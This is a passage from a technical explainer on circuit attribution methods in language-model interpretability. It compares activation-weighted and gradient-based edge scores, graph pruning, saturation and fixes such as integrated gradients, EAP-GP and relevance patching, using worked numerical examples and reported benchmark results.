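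If we add an error node that contributes −1 to k, the activation of k falls to 2, its edge to d becomes −3, and d rises to 3. The inputs to k have shares of 0.75 from u and 0.25 from the error, and the inputs to d have shares of 0.67 from u and 0.33 from k. The share of influence on d that starts at u is 0.67 + 0.33 × 0.75 = 0.92, and the share that starts at the error is 0.33 × 0.25 = 0.08.

Ameisen and colleagues use the same idea to score a whole graph. Their replacement score is the share of influence on the output that starts from the prompt's tokens instead of from error nodes. On one prompt it was 0.61 with a cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 with per-layer transcoders, although the completeness scores were almost equal at 0.80 and 0.78. The replacement scores probably differ because the score measures influence along whole paths, and the longer paths of per-layer transcoders lose a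 share of that influence to error at every step.

### Pruning the graph

The pruning algorithm first ranks nodes by their influence on the logits, giving more weight to more likely output tokens, and keeps the top nodes that together account for 80% of the total influence. It then recomputes influence in the smaller graph and scores each edge by multiplying its share of the target node's input by the target's influence on the logits. It keeps the highest-scoring edges that together make up 98% of the total edge score.

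Ameisen and colleagues say they chose the thresholds by hand to keep graphs readable. Others have mostly used similar values. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* uses the same two thresholds, and *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) uses 80% for features and 95% for edges.

The default settings typically reduce the number of nodes by a factor of about 10 and the number of edges by a factor of about 500, while the graph explains about 20% less of the behaviour. The table gives results for one prompt, in which the model completes an acronym.

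| Node threshold | Nodes kept | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

The 20% refers to this completeness score, which here counts pruned nodes as errors. Computing the score involves no ablation, so a score of 0.70 does not mean that the 55 nodes alone would preserve 70% of the model's behaviour.

Even a pruned graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so researchers usually group similar features by hand. In the acronym prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", three features respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. Ameisen and colleagues merge them because only the word's first letter matters here and all three have positive edges to the same later features. The simplified graph has three main paths, from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", through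 features that promote each initial, to the output *DAG*.

### Pruning during the backward pass

Ge and colleagues use a different pruning method, which they call hierarchical attribution. It scores each node as the backward pass from the output reaches it, multiplying the node's activation by its gradient. If the score is below a threshold, the algorithm immediately sets the node's gradient to zero, so earlier nodes get no credit for acting through it. Ordinarily, low-scoring nodes are removed only after the backward pass is finished, so the surviving nodes keep credit for paths through removed nodes.

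In the three-node example without the error, u scores 1.5 and k scores −4.5. With a threshold of 2, the ordinary method removes both. Hierarchical attribution reaches k first and removes it, which raises u's score to 6, so u stays. The drawback is that the algorithm removes nodes that suppress the output, however strong their effect, because the threshold is positive and applies to signed scores. In this example, the remaining circuit gives d a value of 6, when its true value is 1.5.

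Ge and colleagues prove that the scores of a circuit's starting nodes sum to the value the circuit gives its output, so they can grade a circuit without ablating anything. They compared the two methods on 20 prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bag to", which GPT-2 small completes with *Mary*. Hierarchical attribution recovered more of the output logit for the same number of nodes. Grading without ablation avoids the problem of other components compensating for an ablated one. It also means the comparison took place entirely within the linear graph.

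### What "more accurate edges" means

Hanna and colleagues say they built *circuit-tracer* around transcoder graphs instead of SAE feature circuits because transcoders provide "more accurate edges", but they don't support this with an experiment comparing the two kinds of edge. By "accurate" they mean that the score is the exact direct effect in the replacement model, whereas a gradient through the original MLPs only approximates the effect of a large change, such as removing a feature.

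Hanna and colleagues name two limits. The attention patterns are frozen, and the graph may miss important mechanisms when a large share of the influence comes from error nodes.

Convenience is another reason to prefer these graphs. Marks and colleagues' method needs a metric and usually a dataset of paired inputs, while *circuit-tracer* needs only a single prompt. By default it traces back from the ten most likely next tokens, or from fewer if fewer cover 95% of the probability. It works with models of up to 14 billion parameters, compared with 2 billion for earlier open-source tools.

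Hanna and colleagues traced how Gemma-2-2B completes a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and found features for Texas between *Dallas* and *Austin*. They multiplied the activations of the Texas features by −4 and set features for California, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, to ten times their original values. The model's most likely answer changed from *Austin* to *Sacramento*. This is good evidence that the model uses those features to choose the capital, but much weaker evidence that the edge scores are accurate, because a graph with the right features and badly wrong weights could have led to the same experiment.

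## When do the two scores agree, and what makes them differ?

An activation-weighted score, like a gradient-based one, is a gradient multiplied by a change in activation. Its gradient comes from the linear copy of the model, and its change is measured from zero. The two scores therefore differ because of a few separate choices, and if a researcher makes those choices the same way for both, the scores are equal apart from the sign.

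### The weight is a gradient

In a linear function, the weight on an input is also the slope. If h = 0.2a + 3, then raising a by one unit raises h by 0.2, whatever the value of a. In the local replacement model, a target's pre-activation h_t is a linear function of the activations of earlier features, so

w(s→t) = ∂h_t / ∂a_s

Ameisen and colleagues give this as an alternative definition of their weight, and Yang and colleagues use it as the main one. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) derives the same result for transcoders in an image model. Those transcoders keep only the k most active features, and the derivation assumes that this selection does not change.

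The activation-weighted score is therefore

A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t) = (a_s − 0) · ∂h_t/∂a_s

Within the linear copy, this is also exactly how much h_t would fall if the source were zero. Ancona and colleagues write the effect of removing an input as the input's value times its average slope between zero and that value. A linear function has a constant slope, so the average equals the local slope. In the original model, the slope can change between zero and the input's value, for example if the target has a maximum value.

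The signs differ because, with a zero baseline, Marks and colleagues' score estimates the effect of removing the source, while A measures what the source contributes.

### Four choices

Someone computing an edge score has to decide whether to multiply by an activation, which model to take the gradient through, what baseline to use, and whether the target is the next feature or the model's output.

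Without the activation, the score is a sensitivity. In the linear copy, that sensitivity is the weight w, and its prompt-independent part is the virtual weight. Ameisen and colleagues found that many large virtual weights have no effect in practice. They sampled 1,000 features and recorded which pairs were active together over about 150 million tokens. Even among positive weights beyond the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion joined features that were never active together.

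They deal with this by bringing the activation back as an average over a dataset. If V is the virtual weight from s to t, their two versions are

expected residual attribution = V · E[a_s, counted only where t is active]

target-weighted version = V · E[a_t a_s] / E[a_t]

The target-weighted score gives more weight to tokens on which the target is strongly active. Ameisen and colleagues ranked the connections of a feature that promotes names of games, and many more of the top connections were interpretable under this score than under the raw virtual weights. Some connections with tiny virtual weights also scored highly, so the averages do more than filter out unused connections.

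The choice of model matters only if a nonlinearity lies between the two nodes. Marks and colleagues' residual-to-residual edges have none, so the direct gradient is a fixed dot product, as it is between transcoder features. With a zero baseline, the gradient-based score of each edge into a given target equals its activation-weighted score times the same constant, −∇_d m. If that constant isn't zero, both methods rank the target's sources in the same order by absolute score.

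Freezing some nonlinearities also leaves their slopes unchanged. Ancona and colleagues show that several attribution methods use the ordinary chain rule but replace the slope of each nonlinearity with something else, such as the ratio of its output to its input. For a ReLU, the ratio and the slope are both 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. But Arora and colleagues study Llama 3.1, which uses the SiLU function x · σ(x), where σ is a smooth step from 0 to 1. They freeze σ(x), which makes the slope equal to σ(x). At x = −2, the frozen slope is 0.12 and the true slope is −0.09, so an edge through this neuron has opposite signs in the frozen and unfrozen models.

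Transcoder graphs have no MLP nonlinearity on their edges, but they still require freezing normalisation. Suppose a residual vector has two coordinates, 3 and 4, and normalisation divides it by its length, 5, so the first coordinate becomes 0.6. (The RMSNorm used in Llama does the same up to a constant factor.) The table shows how much of that 0.6 each method credits to each original coordinate.

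| Method | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Activation times frozen gradient | 0.6 | 0 |
| Activation times original gradient | 0.384 | −0.384 |
| Actual fall in the output when the coordinate is removed | 0.6 | −0.4 |

The frozen version gets the first coordinate's effect exactly right but misses the effect of the second, which lowers the output by making the vector longer. The original gradient is nearly right about the second coordinate's effect but underestimates the first's. Its two scores sum to zero because doubling the whole vector leaves the normalised value unchanged. Neither model gives better gradients in every case.

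Freezing makes the scores add up. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system that automatically labels the parts of a circuit, states that in its frozen model the products of activation and gradient at any layer sum to the output logit. Researchers need this property to divide a logit among its causes, but they may not need it to predict an ablation.

Edge scores also differ in how much of the linear copy they include. *Circuit Insights* (2025), which uses connections between features to help interpret them, multiplies the source's activation by only the decoder–encoder dot product. This leaves out anything that attention carries from source to target. Ameisen and colleagues include that contribution through the frozen Jacobian.

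The choice of target determines what a large score means. Suppose a source has activation 10 and weights of 0.2 to feature t and 0.5 to feature r. Its activation-weighted scores are 2.0 and 5.0, so the edge to r looks more important. But if each unit of t raises the output metric by 0.4 and each unit of r raises it by only 0.01, the edges contribute 0.8 and 0.05 to the metric. The edge to r helps explain r's activation but has little effect on the output.

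### One target, two sources, three scores

The effect of the activation and the baseline is easiest to see with a single target t that receives input only from two features, s1 and s2.

| | s1 | s2 |
|---|---|---|
| Activation on the clean prompt | 10 | 1 |
| Activation on the counterfactual prompt | 9 | 0 |
| Weight onto t | 0.2 | 1.5 |

The pre-activation of t is 10 × 0.2 + 1 × 1.5 = 3.5 on the clean prompt and 1.8 on the counterfactual one.

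s2 ranks first by the bare gradient, at 1.5 compared with 0.2 for s1. A one-unit increase in s2 would raise t more than the same increase in s1, which is useful to know for a small intervention.

Multiplying by the activation ranks s1 first, with a score of 2.0 against 1.5. These scores sum to 3.5 and show where the current value of t comes from. Although t is less sensitive to s1, s1 is active enough to supply more than half of the total.

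If we multiply by the difference in activation between the prompts instead, s2 ranks first again, with a score of 1.5 against 0.2 for s1. These scores sum to 1.7, the amount by which t is higher on the clean prompt. If the prompts differ only in grammatical number, s1 might be a feature for nouns in general and s2 a feature for singular nouns. Someone studying agreement would want s2 at the top, while someone asking why t is active at all would want s1. Activation-weighted graphs use a zero baseline, so they can give high scores to features that are active on almost any prompt.

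The bare gradient and the counterfactual difference give the same numbers here only because both sources change by one unit. If the counterfactual activation of s2 were 0.9 instead of 0, its score would be 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.15, and s1 would rank first with 0.2, while s2 would still rank first by the bare gradient.

### What happens when the units change

A feature's activation has no natural unit. A transcoder feature adds its activation times its decoder vector to the output, so halving every activation and doubling the decoder vector has no effect on the model. Training doesn't determine the unit either, because the loss that Ameisen and colleagues use consists of a reconstruction error and a sparsity penalty that depends on the activation times the decoder's length, and this rescaling changes neither. Marks and colleagues fix the unit with the sensible convention of giving every feature direction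 a length of 1.

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, use the term affine scale invariance for the requirement that a variable's units and zero point not affect how much credit it gets. For example, temperature should get the same credit whether a model takes it in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

Suppose we measure a source in units k times larger. Its activation becomes a_s/k, its decoder vector grows by a factor of k, and so does its weight. The activation-weighted score is then

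(a_s/k) · (k w) = a_s w

and stays the same. The bare gradient becomes k w. If we measure s1 in units ten times larger, it has activation 1 and weight 2.0. The bare gradient now ranks s1 first, with 2.0 against 1.5 for s2, although nothing in the model has changed. A ranking by bare gradient is therefore meaningful only if there is a good reason to compare one unit of the first source with one unit of the second.

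A change of units doesn't affect the score based on the counterfactual difference, as long as the baseline is converted too. The counterfactual activation of s1 becomes 0.9, and (1 − 0.9) × 2.0 is still 0.2. Sun and Sundararajan (2011), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, prove this for a class of methods that add up gradients along a path from a baseline to the actual input. Rescaling a variable multiplies its change and divides its gradient by the same factor, so the two effects cancel at every point on the path.

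Moving the zero point, however, changes a score that uses a zero baseline. If a model's output rises by 0.2 for each degree Celsius, a temperature of 10°C gets a score of 0.2 × 10 = 2.0. In Fahrenheit, the same temperature is 50°F and the slope is about 0.111 per degree, so the score is 5.6. The score is 2.0 again only if we also convert the baseline from 0°C to 32°F. Zero is a more natural baseline for sparse features than for temperatures, since it means that the feature is inactive.

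The target's units cause more trouble for activation-weighted scores. If we measure t in units k times larger, its encoder vector shrinks by a factor of k, and every edge into it shrinks as well:

A(s→t) becomes a_s w / k

The full product of Marks and colleagues has another factor that compensates. One new unit of t is worth k old ones, so the gradient of the metric with respect to t grows by a factor of k:

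(k ∇_t m) · (w/k) · (a_patch − a_clean) = ∇_t m · w · (a_patch − a_clean)

The next table applies both changes to the example, assuming that each original unit of t raises the metric by 0.4. Each cell gives the score for s1 and then for s2.

| Score | Original units | Units of s1 ten times larger | Units of t ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare gradient | 0.2, 1.5 | 2.0, 1.5 | 0.02, 0.15 |
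| Activation-weighted | 2.0, 1.5 | 2.0, 1.5 | 0.2, 0.15 |
| Gradient times clean minus counterfactual | 0.2, 1.5 | 0.2, 1.5 | 0.02, 0.15 |
| Full product of Marks and colleagues | −0.08, −0.6 | −0.08, −0.6 | −0.08, −0.6 |

The full product is negative because patching in the counterfactual activations would lower the metric.

Changing the units of t never changes the order of its own sources, so activation-weighted scores are safe for studying one target at a time. The units matter when a researcher compares edges into different targets or applies one cutoff to the whole graph, as Yang and colleagues do. A cutoff of 1 keeps both edges into t in the original units but removes both in the larger ones. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this by dividing each edge's score by the total for its target before pruning. The share of s1 is then 0.57 in both the original units (2.0/3.5) and the new ones (0.2/0.35).

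### Attribution flow

Arora and colleagues remove the target's units in a different way, which also brings in the output. They score edges between MLP neurons, but the formula would work equally well for features. Let v_s and v_t be the activations of the source and the target. With a zero baseline, their edge and node scores are

score(s→t) = v_s · ∂v_t/∂v_s

score(t) = v_t · ∂m/∂v_t

with both gradients taken through the linearised model. The edge score is in units of the target, so they divide it by the target's activation to get a share, then multiply by the target's own score:

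flow(s→t) = [score(s→t) / v_t] · score(t)

In the example, score(t) is 3.5 × 0.4 = 1.4. The shares of s1 and s2 are 0.57 and 0.43, so their flows are 0.8 and 0.6. If we measure t in units ten times larger, its activation is 0.35 and the edge from s1 scores 0.2, but the share is still 0.57. The node score is 0.35 × 4 = 1.4, as before, so the flow is still 0.8.

Substituting the two scores into the formula shows why:

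flow(s→t) = v_s · ∂v_t/∂v_s · ∂m/∂v_t

The target's activation, v_t, cancels, which leaves the formula of Marks and colleagues with a zero baseline and the opposite sign, except that the gradients come from the linearised model. Attribution flow therefore combines the gradients of one family with the target of the other. Arora and colleagues also define a version that averages the gradients along a path from zero to the actual activation, and v_t cancels there too.

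Dividing by v_t also removes the effect of its sign, which matters more for neurons than for sparse features. A neuron in Llama's gated MLP can be negative, and its sign is arbitrary, since reversing one of its input weight vectors and its output weights leaves the model unchanged. This is a change of units with k = −1. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) defines scale invariance for any nonzero factor, which includes k = −1. If t were −3.5 instead of 3.5, the raw score of the edge from s1 would be −2.0, but its share would still be 0.57.

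Flows keep their signs, unlike the shares that Ameisen and colleagues use for pruning. In the earlier example, the edge from u to d scores 6 and the edge from k to d scores −4.5. If each unit of d adds 0.4 to the metric, the flows are 2.4 and −1.8, which sum to d's node score of 0.6. But flows, like any signed scores, can cancel when a researcher adds them up.

*ADAG* leaves out the normalisation and uses v_s · ∂v_t/∂v_s as the edge weight. It describes this as how much of the target's activation came from the source, which is the right quantity for explaining one neuron. The weight's size depends on the target's units, so a ranking of edges across the whole graph is harder to interpret.

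### The scores side by side

The table sorts these scores by the four choices. It includes edge attribution patching (EAP) as *Beyond Patching* (2026) defines it for edges between whole components. "Linearised" means the gradient comes from a model with frozen nonlinearities, and "residual path" means the gradient also leaves out attention.

| Score | Nodes | Multiplied by activation? | Gradient | Baseline | Target |
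|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual weight, Ameisen and colleagues | Transcoder features | No | Linearised, residual path | None | Next feature |
| Transcoder attribution, *Circuit Insights* | Transcoder features | Yes | Linearised, residual path | Zero | Next feature |
| Attribution graph edge, Ameisen and colleagues | Transcoder features | Yes | Linearised | Zero | Next feature |
| Edge weight, Arora and colleagues in *ADAG* | MLP neurons | Yes | Linearised | Zero | Next neuron |
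| Attribution flow, Arora and colleagues | MLP neurons | Yes | Linearised | Zero | Output metric |
| Feature circuit edge, Marks and colleagues | SAE features and errors | Yes | Original | Counterfactual, or zero for single inputs | Output metric |
| EAP, *Beyond Patching* | Attention heads and MLPs | Yes | Original | Counterfactual | Output metric |

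## Why can a gradient miss an edge that matters, and can this be repaired?

The target in the previous section's example responds linearly to its two sources, so its gradients are the same at every activation. In a real model, some responses level off. The gradient there can be close to zero even though removing a source would change the output a lot. Researchers call this saturation, and it leads to false negatives.

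### A ceiling on the output

Suppose that the output equals the target t from the previous example, except that it can't exceed 3:

output = min(0.2 s1 + 1.5 s2, 3)

With s1 at 10 and s2 at 1, the sum is 3.5 and the output is 3. A small change in either source leaves the sum above 3, so both gradients are 0, and multiplying them by an activation still gives 0. Yet removing s1 reduces the sum to 1.5, which lowers the output by 1.5, and removing s2 reduces the sum to 2.0, which lowers the output by 1.0.

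Integrated gradients (IG) uses the average gradient along a path from the baseline to the actual value, instead of the gradient at one point. Suppose s1 rises from 0 to 10 while s2 stays at 1. The sum reaches the ceiling when s1 is 7.5, so the gradient is 0.2 for three quarters of the path and 0 for the rest. The average gradient is 0.15, and multiplying it by the change of 10 in s1 gives 1.5, exactly the effect of removing s1. The same calculation gives 1.0 for s2. IG always matches removal when one source moves alone, because the average slope over an interval multiplied by the interval's length equals the total change.

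The result is different if both sources rise from 0 together. Their sum reaches 3 after 86% of the path, so each source gets 86% of its linear contribution, or 1.71 for s1 and 1.29 for s2. These add up to the whole output of 3, whereas the effects of removing each source separately add up to only 2.5.

| Score for s1, s2 | Ceiling of 3 | Ceiling of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Activation times local gradient | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
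| Fall in output when removed alone | 1.5, 1.0 | 0, 0 |
| IG, each source moved alone | 1.5, 1.0 | 0, 0 |
| IG, both sources moved together | 1.71, 1.29 | 0.57, 0.43 |

With the ceiling at 1, the sources are redundant because either one can reach the ceiling by itself. Removing one changes nothing, so a score of 0 is correct, and a better approximation to patching would also give 0. But a researcher who dropped both edges because of their zero scores would lose the entire output. Moving both sources together gives each a share of the credit, but the scores then wrongly predict the effect of removing only one. Better methods can fix the approximation error caused by a flat gradient, whereas redundancy is a limit of testing one edge at a time.

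### Flat regions inside a transformer

An attention head uses a softmax to turn its match scores into positive weights that sum to 1. When only one key changes, the softmax becomes a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that is flat at both ends, so its gradient there is close to zero. Kramár and colleagues name this flatness as one of two common causes of false negatives in attribution patching.

Suppose a token's match score is 5 above the level at which the token would get half of the head's attention. Its attention weight is then 0.993, and the slope is only 0.0066. If patching lowers the match score by 7, the weight falls by 0.874, but the gradient predicts a fall of 0.047, about a nineteenth as much. The gradient can also greatly overestimate an effect. At the midpoint, where the slope is 0.25, it predicts that raising the score by 7 will raise the weight by 1.75, but the weight can't rise by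 more than 0.5. Overestimates are less harmful because a researcher who patches the top-ranked nodes will discover them.

Normalisation causes a different problem. In the earlier example with residual coordinates of 3 and 4, the two scores from the original gradient cancelled, so the residual vector as a whole scores zero, although removing it would leave the next sublayer with no input.

A gradient can miss an edge into a sparse feature that is inactive on the clean input, because the feature's ReLU has zero slope there. Suppose a plural-verb feature has a pre-activation of −1 on "The teacher". Patching in "The teachers" raises a plural-noun feature from 0 to 3, and if the direct weight between the two features is 1, the plural-verb feature's pre-activation rises to 2. The plural-verb feature switches on, but the edge scores zero under the formula of Marks and colleagues, which uses the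 target's slope on the clean input. Both *nodes* can still score highly, since a node's score depends only on what happens after its ReLU. Patching from plural to singular would give the edge a nonzero score, so a dataset with pairs in both directions avoids part of the problem.

Marks and colleagues compared attribution patching with exact patching on 30 inputs from their relative-clause task, scoring SAE features and error terms at each token position. Attribution patching was generally accurate, but it underestimated effects in the layer-0 MLP and the early residual stream. Integrated gradients was much more accurate for these nodes, so they used it for their node scores.

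A likely reason is that an early node's effect has to pass through more nonlinear layers before it reaches the output. The first MLP may also be a special case. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) cites Nanda's finding that this layer works as an "extended embedding" in GPT-2 small, which would mean that patching it has much the same effect as changing the input token. A linear approximation works poorly for a change that large.

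### Recomputing the attention weights

AtP\* (2024), one of the earliest repairs, makes two changes to attribution patching. It scores nodes rather than edges, and Kramár and colleagues designed it for MLP neurons and for the queries, keys, values and outputs of attention heads.

The first change computes the saturated softmax exactly. For a query, the software combines the patched query with the clean keys, calculates the new attention weights, and multiplies the change in those weights by the gradient of the metric with respect to them. Everything after the attention weights is still approximated linearly. In the example above, this replaces the predicted fall of 0.047 with the true fall of 0.874. A naive version for keys would take computation proportional to the cube of the prompt's length, but Kramár and colleagues found a way to reduce this to the square. Correcting all keys and queries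 takes less compute than two forward passes.

The second change deals with cancellation, which can make the gradient miss a node even when no part of the model is saturated. Suppose a node's direct effect on the metric is 5 and its indirect effect, through a later layer, is −4.5, for a total of 0.5. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by just 10%, giving −4.95, the estimated total is 0.05, a tenth of the true value.

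Kramár and colleagues' remedy, GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once for each layer, setting the gradient through that layer to zero each time. It then averages the absolute values of the estimates. When it drops the layer that carries the −4.95, the estimate rises to 5. In a 36-layer model where one layer carries the whole indirect effect, the average is 0.19. That is still well below 0.5, but it is almost four times the original estimate and may be enough to get the node checked.

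On a test prompt with Pythia-12B, most of the improvement came from recomputing the softmax, while GradDrop corrected the scores of a few badly underrated neurons. To test whether cancellation caused the underrating, Kramár and colleagues divided each node's direct effect by its total effect, since a high ratio suggests that an indirect effect is cancelling a direct one. The three most significant neurons that GradDrop corrected had ratios of 5.35, 12.2 and 0. The first two fit the explanation well. The third neuron has no direct effect, so any cancellation there must be between indirect paths.

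Cancellation also matters for feature edges, but only in the metric's gradient at the target. If the paths from the target to the output nearly cancel, a small error in one path can shrink the scores of all the edges into that target.

AtP\* does not correct for other flat regions, including inactive features and saturated MLP neurons. Kramár and colleagues therefore add a check that would work with any approximate score. They exclude the top-ranked nodes, patch random subsets of the rest, and use the results to statistically bound the size of any missed effect.

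### Averaging over activations or over inputs

IG needs a path, and researchers have put it in two different places. Marks and colleagues interpolate the activation itself:

score(a) = (1/N) Σ_α ∇ₐm (at a = α a_clean + (1 − α) a_patch) · (a_patch − a_clean)

They use N = 10 equally spaced values of α, starting from 0. If s1 and s2 each move alone, with a zero baseline and the ceiling at 3, ten steps give sizes of 1.6 and 1.05, close to the exact 1.5 and 1.0.

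In practice, the software has to interpolate two nodes separately if one feeds the other, but it can process all the features of one component in the same pass. This saves a lot of computation, but the features of that component then move together, as in the last row of the ceiling table. Their scores are shares of a joint effect, and can differ from the effect of removing each feature alone.

Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which Hanna and colleagues introduced in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, interpolates the input embeddings instead. The software blends the embeddings of the clean and counterfactual prompts in several proportions, runs the model on each blend, and averages the gradient at the edge's endpoint. If z and z′ are the clean and counterfactual embeddings, the score of an edge from u to v is

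(z′_u − z_u) · (1/m) Σₖ ∇_v L (at z′ + (k/m)(z − z′))

where k runs from 1 to m. (Here m is the number of steps, not the metric.) Each run gives the gradients for every edge in the model, so the number of runs doesn't grow with depth. EAP-IG can also use KL divergence as its loss, which ordinary EAP can't, because that loss has a nonzero gradient on the blends.

The saving can introduce an error, because when the input moves in a straight line, the activations inside the model generally don't. Suppose the input x goes from 0 to 1, an activation is u = x², and the metric is u². The metric rises by 1. Averaging its gradient with respect to u over evenly spaced values of u gives 1, as it should, but averaging over evenly spaced values of x gives only 2/3. EAP-IG scores therefore need not match the effect of patching, even with unlimited steps.

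Hanna and colleagues tested EAP-IG on edges between the attention heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small, using six tasks. They scored every edge with EAP, EAP-IG and exact patching, then built circuits by starting at the output and repeatedly adding the highest-scoring edge that led into the circuit. To measure faithfulness, they replaced the activations on every edge outside the circuit with counterfactual ones.

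| Task | Example | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification (IOI) | After a mention of Mary and John: "John gave a bottle of milk to" | EAP and EAP-IG level off at 0.6, and exact patching passes 0.8 |
| Gender bias | "The nurse said that" | EAP and EAP-IG both exceed 0.8 but trail exact patching in circuits of up to 500 edges |
| Greater-than | "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" | EAP-IG leads EAP by about 0.1 in small circuits |
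| Capital to country | "Tirana, the capital of" | EAP-IG leads EAP by at least 0.2 |
| Subject–verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet" | EAP finds no faithful circuit below 1,000 edges |
| Hypernymy (naming a category) | "diamonds, and other" | EAP-IG leads EAP by a wide margin |

The agreement result suggests the same weakness that Marks and colleagues found with features. EAP scored the edge from the input embeddings to the first MLP too low, although a faithful circuit needs that edge. Its circuits of 100 and 200 edges contained so many heads without inputs that pruning left them empty. Hanna and colleagues compared EAP and EAP-IG again in GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B, with 100 examples per task, and EAP-IG did better wherever the difference was clear.

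The evidence that EAP-IG estimates each edge's effect more accurately than EAP is mixed. Its average error was usually smaller, but only by a tiny fraction of the error itself. Its scores had a higher Pearson correlation with exact patching, above 0.8 on every task, but it ranked the full list of edges less accurately than EAP did. It matched exact patching better than EAP did on the top 50 edges or fewer. Its advantage therefore seems to come from finding a few critical edges that EAP misses.

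This may explain why EAP-IG needs so few steps. Accurate integration usually takes 20 to 300 steps, but three were enough in Hanna and colleagues' tests on IOI, greater-than and gender bias, and they settled on five. They also tried averaging just two gradients, one from the clean input and one from the counterfactual, and EAP-IG beat this baseline only on subject–verb agreement. In the ceiling example, averaging the gradients at the two ends gives 1.0 for s1 and 0.75 for s2. Both are too low, but they are no longer zero and are in the right order, which is enough to keep the edges.

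Hanna and colleagues also compared EAP-IG with an edge version of interpolating activations, which they attribute to Marks and colleagues, and the two performed about equally well. However, the edge formula that Marks and colleagues published doesn't use IG. It takes both gradients at the clean values, even when the node scores come from IG. With the ceiling at 3, IG gives t a score of magnitude 3, but the gradient of the output with respect to t is 0 on the clean input, so both edges into t score 0. The circuit would then include t as an important node without showing what drives it. An activation-weighted graph would give these edges 2.0 and 1.5, because the ceiling comes after t and doesn't affect their scores.

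### A path that avoids the flat regions

The gradient can still be almost zero along much of a straight path. *EAP-GP* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) found that, for one edge in the IOI task, the gradient was close to zero over the first and last fifths of the path. If the average uses only five steps, a good part of them fall in these regions and add almost no information.

Edge attribution patching with GradPath (EAP-GP) uses the model's outputs to determine the path. It starts at the clean activation and measures how far the model's output is from the output it would give with the counterfactual activation. It then steps in the direction that reduces the square of this distance fastest, and repeats this five times. The score is the average gradient of the loss at the points along this path, times the total change in activation.

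Zhang and colleagues compared EAP, EAP-IG and EAP-GP on the same six tasks in three sizes of GPT-2. The edges again joined whole components. The next table shows the faithfulness of IOI circuits that each keep about 2.5% of the model's edges.

| Model | EAP | EAP-IG | EAP-GP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 56.9% | 62.5% | 80.1% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 62.4% | 69.5% | 72.9% |
| GPT-2 XL | 82.3% | 81.3% | 83.0% |

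Zhang and colleagues' headline gain of 17.7 percentage points is for GPT-2 Small. On the same task, the gain shrinks to about 3 points in GPT-2 Medium and 2 in GPT-2 XL, where plain EAP does about as well as either repair. They report a larger gain for subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 Small, where EAP-GP leads EAP-IG by about 23 points in circuits that keep 1% of the edges. On hypernymy, EAP-GP leads in all three models, by about 14 points in the smallest GPT-2 XL circuit.

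EAP-IG wins some of the other comparisons, mostly by small margins. Zhang and colleagues' tables also conflict on the greater-than task in GPT-2 Small. At the same circuit size, one table has EAP-GP ahead, 99.8% to 97.6%, and another has EAP-IG ahead, 99.5% to 99.0%. Differences of a point or two in these tables therefore mean little.

The adaptive path also has weaknesses. EAP-GP chooses the first step using the gradient at the clean activation, where saturation may have made that gradient very small. In the ceiling example the gradient is exactly zero, so it gives no direction. A real model's gradient will rarely be exactly zero, but normalising the step magnifies whatever small gradient is left, including noise. Zhang and colleagues report that using more than five steps can make circuits worse, and suggest that the path starts to oscillate as it nears the counterfactual.

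EAP-GP also loses IG's guarantee that scores add up to the total change. A true path integral, as in IG, multiplies each gradient by the step taken at that point, so the scores add up to that total. EAP-GP multiplies the average gradient by the overall change, which can give a different result on a curved path.

### Relevance patching

Averaging gradients isn't the only option. Relevance patching (RelP) keeps the single backward pass of attribution patching but changes the derivatives it uses:

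score(a) = ρₐ · (a_patch − a_clean)

RelP replaces the gradient ∇ₐm with the coefficient ρₐ, which comes from layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that divides a model's output among its inputs by working backwards one layer at a time. In terms of the previous section's four choices, RelP takes its gradient from a linearised model but keeps a counterfactual baseline and still targets the output metric.

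The rules are meant to ensure conservation, so that the total credit stays the same from layer to layer. If the output is 3, each layer's activations, multiplied by their coefficients, should also sum to 3. Ordinary gradients violate conservation in several places, and Rezaei Jafari and colleagues list a rule for each.

For normalisation, the rule treats the denominator as a constant, so the residual vector with coordinates 3 and 4 passes on its full credit of 0.6 instead of 0.

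For an activation function such as GELU or SiLU, the rule keeps the ratio of output to input fixed. Applied to the ceiling of 3, it uses a slope of 3/3.5 = 0.86 instead of zero. With a zero baseline, s1 and s2 then score 1.71 and 1.29, the same as when IG moves them together. The scores match because, if a function is zero at zero, its average slope between zero and some input equals the ratio of its output to that input. RelP therefore gets the result of joint IG for one such nonlinearity from a single backward pass, but the two methods generally differ across many layers.

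The rule for attention freezes the attention weights, as the activation-weighted graphs do. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues describe this rule but didn't use it in their experiments, so their gradients still passed through the softmax. Linear layers need no special rule, though there are optional ones for reducing noise or emphasising positive contributions.

The half rule corrects double counting when two numbers that depend on the same input are multiplied. This happens in each hidden unit of the gated MLPs in models such as Qwen2. If the numbers are 3 and 4, the product is 12, but activation times gradient gives 12 to each factor, for a total of 24. The half rule halves both gradients, so each factor gets 6. If patching sets both numbers to zero, the product falls by 12, which matches the half rule's total. If patching sets only the first number to zero, the product still falls by 12, but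 the half rule predicts 6 and the ordinary gradient is right. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues applied the rule only to Qwen2 and Gemma 2, the models they tested that have gated MLPs.

Conservation guarantees that credit adds up, but the score may still fail to predict the result of patching. In the two-source example, the counterfactual prompt lowers s1 from 10 to 9 and s2 from 1 to 0. With a ceiling of 3, the effects are as follows.

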